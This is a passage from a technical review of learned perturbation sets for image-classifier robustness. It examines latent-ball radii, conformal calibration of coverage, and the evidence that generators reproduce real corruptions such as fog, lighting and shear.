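Later work describes the result more broadly. Wu and colleagues write that if training bounds the "population-level loss", then "for any clean and perturbed pair" from a real shift there is a latent vector within a small radius that decodes to within a small distance of the perturbed image. But a population-level loss is an average, so it can be low even if the model fails on every foggy photograph, provided fog is rare enough. They also write that the result holds "with high probability over the latent space", but Theorem 1 guarantees that the latent vector exists whenever the premises hold. The share 1 − α only determines r and the error bound. A thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025),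 repeats this description almost word for word.

Wu and colleagues concede in their discussion of limitations that the conditions may not hold in practice, and they want people to check what the generator has captured. They also tested radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which are far from what the maximum-length rule would give. For fog on CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 84, 64 and 11 out of 100 photographs at these radii, respectively. A proof at radius 0.5 applies to a real foggy photograph only if the generator can produce a close enough match from a latent vector of length 0.5 or less.

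*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark with the same issue. The verifier has to prove that a classifier correctly labels every sheared digit generated from a latent ball, whose centre comes from a prior network. The benchmark's stated purpose is robustness to real-world shifts, but a proof establishes this only if the ball's radius is large enough to include real shears.

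### The bound for corrupted photographs

The theorem applies to individual pairs, but Wong and Kolter publish averages, so these numbers are only illustrative. For the corrupted photographs, the average KL divergence is 69.3. Doubling it gives ΣKᵢ = 138.6, and √(ΣKᵢ) is about 11.8. The published mean and standard deviation imply that the actual encodings are somewhat shorter, with a root-mean-square length of 8.4.

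The latent space has about 500 dimensions. A standard normal distribution in 500 dimensions has half its probability within r ≈ 22.4 of the centre. Since B is at least 1, the theorem's radius is at least

22.4 + 11.8 ≈ 34,

compared with the 28 that the maximum-length rule gave. In fact it must be larger. Even if the divergence were spread evenly over all 500 dimensions, which is the most favourable case, each Kᵢ would be 0.28 and B would be about 1.39. The radius would then be about 43.

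At half the probability, the theorem's error bound is twice the reconstruction error, or about 0.0011 per value. This is lower than the 0.006 found by searching the ball of radius 28, but the bound applies to a larger ball.

Accepting a smaller share of the probability allows only a small reduction in r before the error bound becomes useless, because nearly all draws in 500 dimensions have a length close to 22. A radius of r = 20 contains only about 0.04% of the probability, so the theorem divides the reconstruction error by 0.0004 and the bound rises to about 1.6 per value. Random members of the set have an average error of 0.029.

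Much of the gap between 28 and 43 probably comes from the proof rather than the generator. The triangle inequality adds two distances as if they lay along the same direction. In 500 dimensions, a random draw is nearly perpendicular to any fixed offset, so the squares of the distances add instead. This is why the earlier estimate put typical encoder draws within about 25.5 of the prior's centre, inside the measured ball. The theorem therefore gives no reason to enlarge the ball to 43, though it doesn't establish that 28 is enough either.

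### Encodings inside the ball that decode badly

The maximum-length rule does not use decoded images, so the radius does not show how well an encoding reproduces its target. An encoding can produce a poor match even when it is well inside the ball.

The rule works badly for the generators that add noise to MNIST digits. It gave them radii of 28 and 29, almost the same as for the corrupted photographs, even though the earlier comparison suggested that they do little better than returning the original digit unchanged. In the worst case, the decoder ignores the latent vector, which matters more for sentences than for images.

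An otherwise good perturbation set can appear to cover an unfamiliar variation when it does not. The encoder might map a shadow it has never seen to a point near the centre because it was not trained to put shadows anywhere else, which would give that pair a short encoding length. Evaluations therefore have to report the encoding length together with the error of the decoded image.

### Encodings where the prior has almost no probability

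Choosing a ball that contains, say, 95% of the prior's probability would give a poor estimate of the radius, because the encodings lie in a region where the prior has very little probability. For the corrupted photographs, a ball of radius 3.9 contains half of the test encodings, but a draw from the 500-dimensional prior lands in that ball with probability about 10⁻²⁷⁵.

The prior's density is highest at the centre, but far more volume lies further out, so nearly all draws have a length of about 22. Training does not require the encoder's means to have this length, and the KL penalty pulls them towards the centre.

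This makes random samples a poor check on the part of the ball where real variations are encoded. Restricting the samples to radius 3.9 doesn't fully solve this, because over 99% of them would still have a length above 3.86. They would lie just inside the surface, while the encodings in that ball lie at various depths. A worst-case proof avoids this problem because it covers the whole ball.

Wong and Kolter apply randomized smoothing by adding noise to the latent vector instead of the pixels. They wanted to certify a radius of 10.2, which contains about three quarters of the encodings. This requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.19, and they could not certify a single photograph at this radius. They suggest that the noisy latent vectors are too far out, and give their length as about 23. However, 23 is the typical length for noise with a standard deviation of 1. If they used 3.19 as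 described, the typical length would be about 70, far outside the ball of radius 28. The decoder had hardly any training there, so it may have produced images that no classifier could label consistently.

### Shorter routes to the same image

The encoder maps x̃ to one latent vector, but others may decode to the same image. The foggy street in the table has a standardised offset of (3, 4), which has length 5. If the decoder's output does not depend on the second coordinate, then (3, 0) produces the same fog with a length of 3. A ball of radius 4 would then cover the pair even though it excludes the encoding.

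Training discourages such detours because the unused 4 increases the KL penalty. But the penalty's weight was only 0.01 for the corrupted photographs, so a detour raised the training loss only slightly. The share of encodings inside a ball can therefore be lower than the ball's coverage, and the maximum-length rule can produce a larger ball than necessary. The share can also be higher than the coverage, because some encodings decode badly.

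A more direct measure would be the length of the shortest latent vector that decodes to within the tolerance:

λ(x, x̃) = min { ‖u‖ : d( g(μ(x) + u·σ(x), x), x̃ ) ≤ δ }.

A ball of radius ε covers a pair exactly when λ is at most ε, and a pair that no latent vector reproduces has an infinite λ. As with the approximation error, a search can only find an upper bound on λ. It could start from the encoder's proposed latent vector and shorten it step by step while the decoded image stays within the tolerance. This would take more work than computing the encoding length, which needs only one pass through the encoder and the prior network, but it would also check the decoded image.

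## Setting the radius by a quantile of held-out pairs

Under the maximum-length rule, one unusual validation pair can set the radius for every input, and the rule gives no estimate of what share of new pairs the ball should contain. The alternative is to choose that share first, say 90%, and use a radius that contains about 90% of the held-out pairs. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for building sets that contain a new observation with a chosen probability, gives the exact rank of the held-out length to use as the radius and a short proof that the coverage also holds for new pairs.

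### The split-conformal rule

One trains the networks on part of the data and keeps n other pairs as a calibration set. Each calibration pair gets a score, which is the radius that the ball would need for that pair. For now, let the score be the encoding length. To contain a new pair with probability at least 1 − α, the radius should be the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k exceeds n, there are too few pairs for the chosen probability, and the rule gives an infinite radius.

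Take 19 pairs with these invented encoding lengths:

0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7, 3.1, 8.6.

With α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is 3.1. The maximum-length rule would give 8.6 because of a single pair.

The proof requires the calibration pairs and the new pair to be exchangeable, which means that all orderings of the n + 1 pairs are equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is at most k, so

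P(new score ≤ radius) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only increase this probability. In the example, the new pair falls outside the ball only if its score ranks 19th or 20th out of 20, which has a probability of 10%.

Nothing in the proof assumes that the networks are any good. A poor encoder may produce long encodings, and the radius grows to match.

The n + 1 in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. With 10 pairs, 90% of the calibration scores are at or below the ninth smallest, but the probability that a new score is at or below it is only 9/11, or 82%. The rule therefore uses the tenth. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 pairs, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. The maximum-length rule is the case k = n, so it also has a guarantee, n/(n + 1).

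This probability is over the calibration data and the new input together, as *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) points out. The radius from a particular calibration set may cover more or less than 90% of new pairs. With 19 pairs, one calibration set in 20 gives a radius that covers less than about 77%. With 1,000 pairs, about 95% of calibration sets give a radius that covers between 88% and 92%.

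Exchangeability fails if the calibration pairs were also training pairs, since training shortens their encodings. It also fails if the new pairs contain a kind of corruption that the calibration set lacks.

### What a quantile of encoding lengths covers

When the scores are encoding lengths, the guarantee is that the encoder will place at least 90% of new variations inside the ball. The ball may still lack close matches for those variations, because the decoder can reconstruct a variation poorly from its encoding.

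For lighting, half of the encodings have a length of at most 7.35. Wong and Kolter trained a model to label the materials in a photograph and certified 12.4% of pixels as correct at that radius. They describe this as certifying robustness to 50% of lighting perturbations. Strictly, the ball of that radius contains 50% of the encodings, and one would have to measure separately how many of those decode to within a useful tolerance.

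The gap closes if the generator is invertible. *CONTRA* (2026) uses a normalizing flow, a network that matches every output to exactly one latent vector. The method takes the conformal quantile of the encoding lengths as the radius of a latent ball and maps the ball to the output space. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) writes the resulting region as

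{ y : ‖f(y | x)‖ ≤ r },

where f maps an output y to its latent vector and r is the calibrated radius. An output belongs to the region exactly when its encoding belongs to the ball, so covering one means covering the other. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) proposes the same algorithm under the name L-CP and also allows measures other than length.

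An invertible flow needs as many latent dimensions as its output has, which is 3,072 for a small colour photograph, compared with about 500 in Wong and Kolter's generator. Because the flow can produce any image from some latent vector, only the radius keeps unwanted images out of the perturbation set.

*Conformal Reliability* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a variational autoencoder, which is closer to Wong and Kolter's setting. It aims to find the worst output that a generative model might plausibly give, such as a caption that calls a guitar a gun. The method builds a region in the latent space, enlarges it by the conformal rule until it contains the chosen share of encodings, and decodes it. The proof for the decoded outputs also assumes that encoding an output and decoding it again reproduces the distribution of the original outputs for each input.

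They measured coverage on synthetic data with two-dimensional outputs, using 4,000 samples for calibration and 4,000 for testing:

| Target | Encodings inside the latent region | Outputs inside the decoded region |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| 98% | 97.7% | 97.6% |

All four figures are within sampling error of their targets. Coverage is slightly lower for the outputs than for the encodings, probably because reconstruction is imperfect, although under the assumption decoding can only raise coverage. Gao and colleagues also varied the reconstruction error and found that coverage stays near the target when the error is small but not when it is large. Coverage may therefore miss its target for photographs, where an autoencoder has to reproduce far more than two numbers.

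*Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces* (2022) gives a different guarantee. The method uses a corrupted image to predict an interval for each meaningful factor in the latent space of StyleGAN, an image generator. Calibration ensures that at most, say, 10% of factors have true values outside their intervals. This is weaker than covering 90% of images. With ten factors, the limit would hold even if every image had one factor outside its interval, leaving no image fully covered. The guarantee also applies to latent values rather than pixels, and doesn't ensure that each latent dimension controls a single factor.

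### A score that covers variations

If the generator isn't invertible, the score has to depend on the decoded image. The natural choice is λ, defined earlier as the length of the shortest latent vector that decodes to within the tolerance (infinite if there is none). None of the methods above calibrates a radius this way, so what follows is derived from the rank argument and is not a published result.

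If we compute λ for n calibration pairs and set the radius ε to the k-th smallest value, the same proof shows that a new exchangeable pair has λ ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α. When ε is finite, λ ≤ ε means that the ball covers the pair.

A search can only find an upper bound λ′ on λ. If the same search procedure scores every pair, the scores λ′ are exchangeable too, and any new pair with λ′ ≤ ε also has λ ≤ ε. The guarantee therefore still holds, although a weak search makes the radius larger than necessary.

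Infinite scores are where this differs most from encoding lengths, which are always finite. In the earlier brightness example, with a tolerance of 0.02, the strong sunlight has λ = 3.3 and the shadow, which the generator cannot produce, has λ = ∞. Suppose 17 of 19 calibration pairs are changes in sunlight and two are shadows. The 18th smallest score is then infinite, so the rule offers no usable radius for 90% coverage. In general, the radius is finite only if the number of infinite scores is at most

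⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 19 pairs and α = 0.1, that is one.

The same limit applies to the whole population of variations. If the generator cannot reproduce 12% of them at any latent vector, no radius covers more than 88%. One then has to retrain the generator, accept lower coverage, or relax the tolerance.

A small calibration set can produce a misleading finite radius. Suppose 12% of variations have infinite scores and we calibrate on 19 pairs. About 32% of the time, at most one of the 19 scores will be infinite, and the rule will return a finite radius for a 90% target that no finite radius can meet. The theorem still holds because the other 68% of calibration sets give an infinite radius, which it counts as covering every variation, even those with infinite scores. But an infinite radius doesn't make the generator produce shadows. With 1,000 pairs, the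 rule returns a misleading finite radius only about 2% of the time. It is therefore worth reporting the number of infinite scores next to the radius.

### Calibrating the tolerance instead

One can also keep the latent region fixed and calibrate δ. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning*, do something very close to this. Their task is to predict several quantities at once, such as a drug's benefit and its side effects. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, build a region in its latent space and decode many points from it. For each calibration example, they measure the distance from the real outcome to the nearest decoded point. The k-th smallest distance becomes a margin, and the final region contains everything within that margin of a decoded point. (In the less common case where the original region already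 covers too much, they shrink it by a similar rule.)

For a perturbation set, this would mean fixing the radius, for example at 28, and ranking the searched approximation errors of the calibration pairs. The k-th smallest error is a tolerance δ at which the set covers a new pair with probability at least 1 − α. Here too, an imperfect search is harmless because it can only overstate the error. The errors are always finite, so any coverage below 100% is reachable with enough pairs. A generator that never learned shadows gets a large δ instead of an infinite radius. That may be no better for a robustness guarantee, because it requires proving that the classifier's answer stays the same over a large distance in pixel space.

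Feldman and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and measured between 89.8% and 90.2% on nine synthetic settings and six real datasets, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. The outputs had between two and four dimensions.

These results are unsurprising, because the random splits make the calibration and test data exchangeable, and the theorem then implies coverage close to 90%. The older methods that Feldman and colleagues calibrated for comparison reached practically the same coverage, even though their regions were 180 to 440 times larger for four-dimensional outputs. After calibration, measuring coverage mostly checks that the code works. A better generator gives a smaller radius or a smaller tolerance at the same coverage.

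### Counting photographs instead of pairs

Wong and Kolter's 12,000 validation pairs for the corrupted photographs come from only 1,000 originals. The 12 pairs from one photograph share an input, and if the prior network gives that input an unusually small scale, all 12 encodings may be long. Using n = 12,000 in the conformal rule therefore wrongly treats the pairs as independent. At 90% coverage, the standard error of a measured coverage is about 0.3 percentage points with 12,000 independent pairs, but close to 1 point if the 12 pairs from each photograph are either all covered or all missed.

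*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the same problem in robotics. Its world model, a network that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions, has two parts that closely resemble the prior network and the encoder. The first predicts the next latent state from the current state and the action, and the second infers it from the resulting camera image. The score is the KL divergence between the two distributions. When both are normal, this divergence is at least half the squared encoding length, so limiting it also limits the encoding length.

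Successive steps of one run depend on each other, so Seo and Bajcsy keep only the largest score from each run and take the quantile over runs. For a simulated car, they use 1,000 held-out runs and α = 0.01, which makes the radius the 991st smallest of the 1,000 largest scores. With probability at least 99%, every step of a new run stays within the radius. Like a quantile of encoding lengths, this radius covers encodings, and it does not show that the model can reproduce the camera image.

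The same idea works for corrupted photographs, but it isn't the only option. The choice depends on what the guarantee should promise:

| Scores to rank | Number of scores | What a 90% radius guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen pair per photograph | 1,000 | A random corruption of a new photograph falls inside with probability at least 90% |
| The largest of each photograph's 12 scores | 1,000 | All 12 corruptions of a new photograph fall inside with probability at least 90% |
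| The pairs with one kind of corruption | 1,000 for each kind | That corruption of a new photograph falls inside with probability at least 90% |

Choosing one pair per photograph wastes data. One can pool all 12,000 scores if the rank allows for a whole new photograph rather than a single new pair. The rank is then ⌈12 × 1,001 × 0.9⌉ = 10,811, whereas wrongly treating the pairs as independent gives 10,801. The new photograph is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so on average at least 90% of its scores are among the 10,811 smallest of all 12,012. Leaving its scores out of the ranking cannot lower the score at that rank, so the 90% bound still holds.

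A correction of ten ranks hardly matters with a thousand photographs, but the correction for lighting is larger. The validation set has 25 scenes, each under 25 lightings, which gives 600 ordered pairs per scene and 15,000 in total. The correct rank for 90% is 14,040, so the radius has to be large enough to cover 93.6% of the validation scores.

### What 25 scenes can support

The maximum-length rule has a simple guarantee for lighting. If a new scene is exchangeable with the 25 validation scenes, the probability that its longest encoding exceeds all of theirs is 1/26. The ball therefore contains all the encodings of a new scene with probability at least 25/26, or about 96%. (This assumes that the new scene contributes lighting pairs in the same way as the validation scenes did.)

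That figure is again an average over possible validation sets. If the radius covers a share c of all scenes, the chance that 25 random scenes all fall inside it is c²⁵. Setting c²⁵ to 0.05 gives c = 0.887, so we can be 95% confident only that the ball covers at least about 89% of scenes. Raising that bound to 99% would take 299 scenes. More lightings of the same 25 scenes would not help. For the corrupted photographs, the same calculation with 1,000 images gives 99.7%.

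With only 25 validation scenes, no conformal rule can give a 99% guarantee for whole scenes, since k would be 26. The 96% guarantee is also doubtful. Wong and Kolter took the validation scenes from a group labelled "drylab" and tested on 30 other scenes that came with the dataset. The label suggests that the validation scenes share a location. If they do, they are not exchangeable with scenes from elsewhere, and the calculation may not apply to a kitchen or an office.

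### Average coverage and coverage of each kind

A quantile can make the ball much smaller. For the corrupted photographs, the maximum-length rule gave a radius of 28, while the encoding lengths on the test set had these quantiles:

| Share of encodings inside | Radius |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
| 75% | 10.2 |

Wong and Kolter don't report the 90% quantile, but their mean of 6.53 and standard deviation of 5.22 bound it. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a tenth of any distribution lies three or more standard deviations above its mean, so a radius of 22.2 contains at least 90% of the encodings. The quantile is between 10.2 and 22.2.

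The jump from 3.9 to 10.2 suggests a mixture of corruptions that need short latent vectors and corruptions that need long ones. Wong and Kolter's breakdown by kind confirms this. A ball of radius 5 contains all the encodings of defocus blur, JPEG compression and motion blur, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. (The remaining kinds are zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation.)

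A ball of radius 5 has an average coverage of at least 50%, because half of all encodings have a length of at most 3.9. If it leaves out five of the 12 kinds entirely, its average coverage is at most 7/12, or 58%. The ball contains essentially none of the encodings of foggy photographs, although somebody who reads "50% coverage" might expect it to contain about half of them.

The classifier's 66.1% accuracy under attack at radius 3.9 is measured within a ball that excludes the encodings of all three weather corruptions. The result is therefore informative about JPEG compression and defocus blur, which Wong and Kolter say the ball largely captures, but hardly at all about fog.

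A higher target reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At a target of 90%, the conformal guarantee for a random pair still allows a set to miss one of the 12 kinds completely, because such a set can cover 92% of the pairs. A quantile rule is likely to miss a particular kind, because the longest encodings don't come equally from all kinds. If a perturbation set is meant to represent bad weather, discarding the longest 10% of encodings could remove much of that weather from the set.

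Grouping the calibration pairs by kind and applying the conformal rule within each group avoids this. For fog, that means ranking the scores of the 1,000 foggy validation pairs and taking the 901st. A new foggy pair is then compared only with other foggy pairs, so the 90% coverage holds for fog by itself. Grouping also solves the problem of dependent pairs, since each photograph appears only once in each group. Seo and Bajcsy use a class-conditional rule like this to set a second threshold, for judging whether a latent state looks familiar. They calibrate it only on familiar states because they have no examples of unfamiliar ones.

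The result is 12 radii, one for each kind of corruption. A claim about fog alone can use the fog radius. A single set for all kinds can use the largest of the 12, which covers at least 90% of each kind. This radius is never larger than the one from ranking each photograph's largest score, because a photograph's score for any one corruption, such as fog, cannot exceed its largest score. The radius from ranking largest scores can be larger because it has to meet a stricter requirement, that all 12 corruptions of the same photograph fall inside the set together.

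Each group needs at least 9 independent units for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. Splitting the 25 lighting scenes into indoor and outdoor ones, for example, might leave one group with too few scenes for a finite radius.

Grouping is most useful with λ as the score, because it shows which kinds of variation the generator cannot make. With 1,000 foggy pairs and a 90% target, the fog radius is finite only if at most 99 scores are infinite. If the generator failed on every foggy photograph, the fog group would have no finite radius, even if the average over all kinds looked good.

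## New images, new scenes and new kinds of corruption

A held-out pair is one that the generator did not see in training, but it can be new in different ways. Suppose a generator has trained on photographs of streets with and without light fog. A tester could hold out:

- another street in light fog, which is a new input with a familiar kind of change
- a street in thick fog, or in light fog at dusk, which is a familiar kind of change at a new strength or in a new combination
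- a street in sleet, which is a kind of change that the training data lacked

Covering the other street shows that the generator can apply fog to scenes that were not in its training data. Of these cases, this is the only one where conformal calibration gives a guarantee, because the guarantee requires the calibration pairs and the new pairs to come from the same source. Covering the other street does not show whether the ball contains thicker fog.

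A generator is more likely to cover a new corruption strength if the training strengths lie on both sides of it. If it was trained on light and thick fog, it can probably produce medium fog, because its output changes gradually with the latent vector. There is less reason to expect thick fog from a generator trained only on light fog.

Results for a new kind of change are the hardest to generalise. Nobody can draw kinds of weather at random from a complete list, so showing that a perturbation set covers sleet is little evidence that it covers hail. A set that misses sleet undermines a guarantee about bad weather, though not one that is only about fog.

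### New digits, photographs and scenes

All the approximation errors that Wong and Kolter report are for new inputs with familiar kinds of change:

| Data | Training inputs | Validation inputs | Test inputs | Changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 59,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | New random rotations, sizes and positions from the training ranges |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 49,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | The same 12 corruptions, at the same severity |
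| Scenes | about 950 | 25 | 30 | The same 25 lighting directions |

When each training digit came with a single fixed altered copy, the generator's searched error on test digits was 0.10. With an unlimited supply of fresh copies, it was 0.11, a difference that is probably due to chance. Wong and Kolter conclude that learning this perturbation set doesn't take many samples.

That would help anyone who can photograph each street only twice, but one copy per digit still adds up to 59,000 examples of a change that four numbers describe (an angle, a size and a position). The generator also contains five spatial transformers, components that rotate, scale and shift an image by amounts computed from the latent vector, so it only has to learn which amounts to use. The generator for corrupted photographs has no built-in component for fog, so it might need more copies. Training it on one random corruption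 per photograph would test this, with 49,000 pairs instead of 588,000.

Of the three tests, only the lighting test uses variations that a camera recorded. The searched error was 0.006 at the lowest resolution, 0.008 with four times as many pixels and 0.009 with 16 times as many. The increase is modest given that Wong and Kolter trained the low-resolution generator for 1,000 passes through the data and then adapted it to the higher resolutions with only 100 and 25 further passes. It may come partly from the edges of sharp shadows, which are hard to place precisely because the generator turns the latent vector into maps of at most 127 × 187 points and stretches these to fit larger images.

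The scenes and lamps are the same at each resolution, so the larger images add no evidence about other kinds of light. Thirty scenes is also a small sample. Even if the set covered every pair in all 30, we could be 95% confident only that it fully covers at least about 90% of similar scenes.

### New strengths and combinations

The CIFAR-10 corruptions come in several severities, but Wong and Kolter trained and tested only on the highest. Their evidence about intermediate corruptions is a set of pictures in which fog gradually turns into defocus blur and then into pixelation. The pictures look plausible, but there is no real photograph to compare them with.

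Milder corruptions would make a simple test, since the software that produced the strongest fog can also add weaker fog to the same test photographs. Researchers could then search the existing ball for each milder version. They would again need the unaltered photograph's error as a baseline.

Existing real photographs can be used to test coverage of new lighting combinations. If pixel values are proportional to light intensity, averaging two photographs of a room, each with a lamp in a different place, gives the photograph with both lamps on at half strength. The generator never trained on two lamps at once, so searching the ball for these averages would measure how well it covers a new combination.

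Alexander Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tests stronger corruption than was used in training, but it measures the accuracy of classifiers. In one experiment, Robey trained a generator to add the lightest of five levels of snow to pictures of traffic signs. Classifiers trained with its output lost 20–25% in accuracy between level 2 and level 5, compared with nearly 40% for classifiers trained without it. This doesn't show that the generator can produce heavy snow. Training on light snow could have taught the classifiers to ignore white specks, which would help in heavy snow too.

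The traffic-sign dataset contains the same picture at different snow levels, so one could measure directly how closely the generator can match level 5. If this generator has two latent dimensions, like the ones Robey illustrates, a fine grid over them would find the closest match almost exactly, which would also avoid the problem of failed searches.

Robey also trained separate generators for brightness and contrast, chained them, and used the combination to train classifiers of house numbers. On images where both had changed, the accuracy of these classifiers was nearly 25% higher than that of ordinary ones. This is again evidence that the generated images are useful for training, but not that the combination reproduces any particular photograph.

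Other experiments in the thesis apply a learned change to a different dataset. A generator that had learned to turn blue backgrounds red on handwritten digits helped classifiers handle the same change in other images. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 89.1% on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, and from 69.3% to 81.4% on pictures of clothing. Robey could easily have measured the generator's error, because software can compute the exact recoloured picture. He shows samples instead and acknowledges that the clothing pictures lose detail and contain artifacts.

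A brightness generator trained on German traffic signs gave mixed results on a second collection of signs. With one training method, it raised accuracy on darkened pictures from 47.6% to 73.0% but made almost no difference on overexposed ones (66.0% and 65.9%). We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the generator fails to produce that kind of overexposure or produces it but the training didn't help.

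### Three corruptions that the generator never saw

Wong and Kolter kept three kinds of corruption out of training altogether: Gaussian blur, spatter (splashes on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. They used these to test classifiers and did not search for them in the latent ball. The accuracies were:

| How the classifier trained | Clean photographs | The 12 familiar corruptions | The three unseen corruptions |
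|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| AugMix, which mixes random edits of each photograph | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% |
| Against small pixel changes in a norm ball | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| On the corrupted copies themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| On random members of the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Against the worst members of the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
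| Randomized smoothing over the learned set, noise 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% |
| Randomized smoothing over the learned set, noise 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% |

Training with the learned set scored 89.9% on corruptions used to train neither the generator nor the classifier, compared with 85.0% for training on the corrupted copies. The rest of the table gives several reasons not to infer from this that the learned set extends to new kinds of corruption.

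The same classifier is already 4.0 points better on clean photographs, so most of its 4.9-point advantage is unrelated to corruption. It loses 4.7 points between clean photographs and unseen corruptions, while the classifier trained on the corrupted copies loses 5.6.

Classifiers can also improve on unseen corruptions without a learned perturbation set. Training against small pixel changes raised accuracy from 68.1% to 82.8%, even though a small norm ball around a clean photograph is very unlikely to contain a heavily spattered version of it. The classifier probably learned to rely less on fine detail, which helps with many corruptions.

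The last four rows show most clearly that accuracy on the unseen corruptions doesn't measure the generator's coverage of them. All four classifiers trained with the same generator, so its ball covers spattered photographs equally well for each of them, yet their accuracy ranges from 65.0% to 89.9%. A classifier that never trained with the generator would also keep its current score even if the ball contained every spattered photograph.

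The published figures are also averages over the three kinds of corruption, so the 89.9% average could combine very different results for Gaussian blur and spatter. Gaussian blur closely resembles the defocus blur that the generator trained on, so the ball may well contain good matches for it. I expect spatter to be harder, because the generator would have to put splashes of the right shape in the right places.

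### How to test coverage of the unseen kinds

Wong and Kolter published their trained generators, so the missing experiment requires no new training. Three unseen corruptions of 10,000 test photographs give 30,000 pairs to search for in the ball of radius 28, a quarter of the number they have already searched for. The encoder was not trained on spatter and may give a poor starting point, so additional searches should start from random points and from the encodings of the same photograph with snow and frost.

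The tolerance could be based on the familiar corruptions, for example the error that 90% of their test pairs stay below. Each unseen corruption then needs its own coverage figure and two baselines, the error of the unaltered photograph and the error of the closest of its 12 familiar corrupted copies. If the brightened copy is as close to the saturated photograph as anything in the ball, the generator has not gone beyond the corruptions it was trained on.

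When the search fails, repeating it with no limit on the length of the latent vector would help show whether the radius is too small or the generator cannot produce the variation.

Three kinds are too few for a broad conclusion. Even if they were a random sample of all kinds of corruption and the set covered all three, we could be 95% confident only that it covers at least 37% of kinds. A larger experiment would train 12 generators, each without one of the familiar corruptions, and test each on the corruption left out of its training. Training one generator took 22 hours on a single graphics card, so training all 12 would take 11 days. Each result could be compared directly with the original generator's. For fog, the comparison would be how well the ball covers the same foggy photographs when training included fog.

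The lighting data allows a similar test with real variations. One could train on 20 of the 25 lighting directions and search for the other five in new scenes. Neighbouring directions resemble each other, so leaving out a whole side of the room would be more informative than leaving out five scattered directions. The original training took 16 hours.

### Coverage evidence in later verification work

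Researchers have since built formal proofs on learned perturbation sets, but with less evidence of coverage than Wong and Kolter gave. Sheng and Wu did measure an error in an early project, *Learning Image Perturbations from Examples* (2021). They trained a generator with a single latent number to rotate handwritten digits. They held out 15% of 10,000 digits for testing and drew the test rotations from the same range as the training rotations.

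Sheng and Wu's test reconstruction loss was 92.3, but it is hard to tell whether this is good. The KL term on the test digits was only 0.0079. If this is an average per pair on the usual scale, the encodings typically lie no more than about 0.13 from the prior's centre, so the latent number carries almost no information about the angle. Sheng and Wu also tried an extra training term that pushed the encoding twice as far out when the rotation doubled. The KL term and the extra term then added up to 0.42, and the reconstruction loss stayed at 92.3. Their sample pictures do show digits turning as the latent number changes, but they report no check that some value of it reproduces a given rotated digit.

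As evidence that their generators capture real shifts, Wu and colleagues cite Wong and Kolter's theorem and show images generated by stepping through the latent space. They report no distance between a generated image and a real variation. As with the digits above, training and test strengths came from the same ranges, so even if they had measured an error, it would have covered only new inputs, not strengths outside those ranges.

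Measuring coverage would be easier here than for Wong and Kolter's photographs. The latent space has eight dimensions instead of about 500, which makes the search less likely to miss a match. Software generated all the changes, so test pairs are plentiful. For shear, which slants a digit, one could plot the searched error against the amount of slant to see where coverage ends.

It could end quite close to the centre of the ball. The shear strengths in training ran from 0.2 to 1.0, so the centre presumably decodes to a digit with a shear of about 0.6. Suppose, generously, that one latent dimension controls the shear perfectly and that the encodings follow the prior's normal distribution. The ball then contains the following shears, shown beside the number of digits that Wu and colleagues certified:

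| Radius | Shears in the ball, under this assumption | Share of the training range | Digits certified out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 8% | 76 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 16% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 38% | 0 |

On these numbers, the proofs for 76 digits apply to about one shear in 12. The real share could well be smaller, because the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.01 in training, which lets encodings spread out further than the prior. The unsheared digit is also not among the training variations, so a proof at a small radius may not include it.

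The sheared-digit benchmark from the 2024 verification competition, described earlier, uses the same kind of set. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list six of the eight competing tools as able to attempt it. The benchmark's description does not report the set's error on real sheared digits. The benchmark can still be used to compare verifiers, which need only a well-defined problem, but a tool's score on it is not evidence that any classifier can handle shear.

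Robey's thesis includes the work with Wu and colleagues as a chapter and relies on the same theorem and sample pictures, so it isn't independent evidence of coverage.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) also learns perturbations, but uses them to estimate a classifier's risk when the probability of each perturbation is unknown. In one of its experiments on CIFAR-10, the learned distribution puts more probability away from the centre, which the paper interprets as exploring the classifier's decision boundaries. Such a distribution can be good at finding errors even if its perturbations don't resemble fog or lamplight. Measuring how well it covers those real variations would still require real pairs. The same search would work for a diffusion model or any other generator with a bounded set of latent inputs.

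## Sets that cover by including too much

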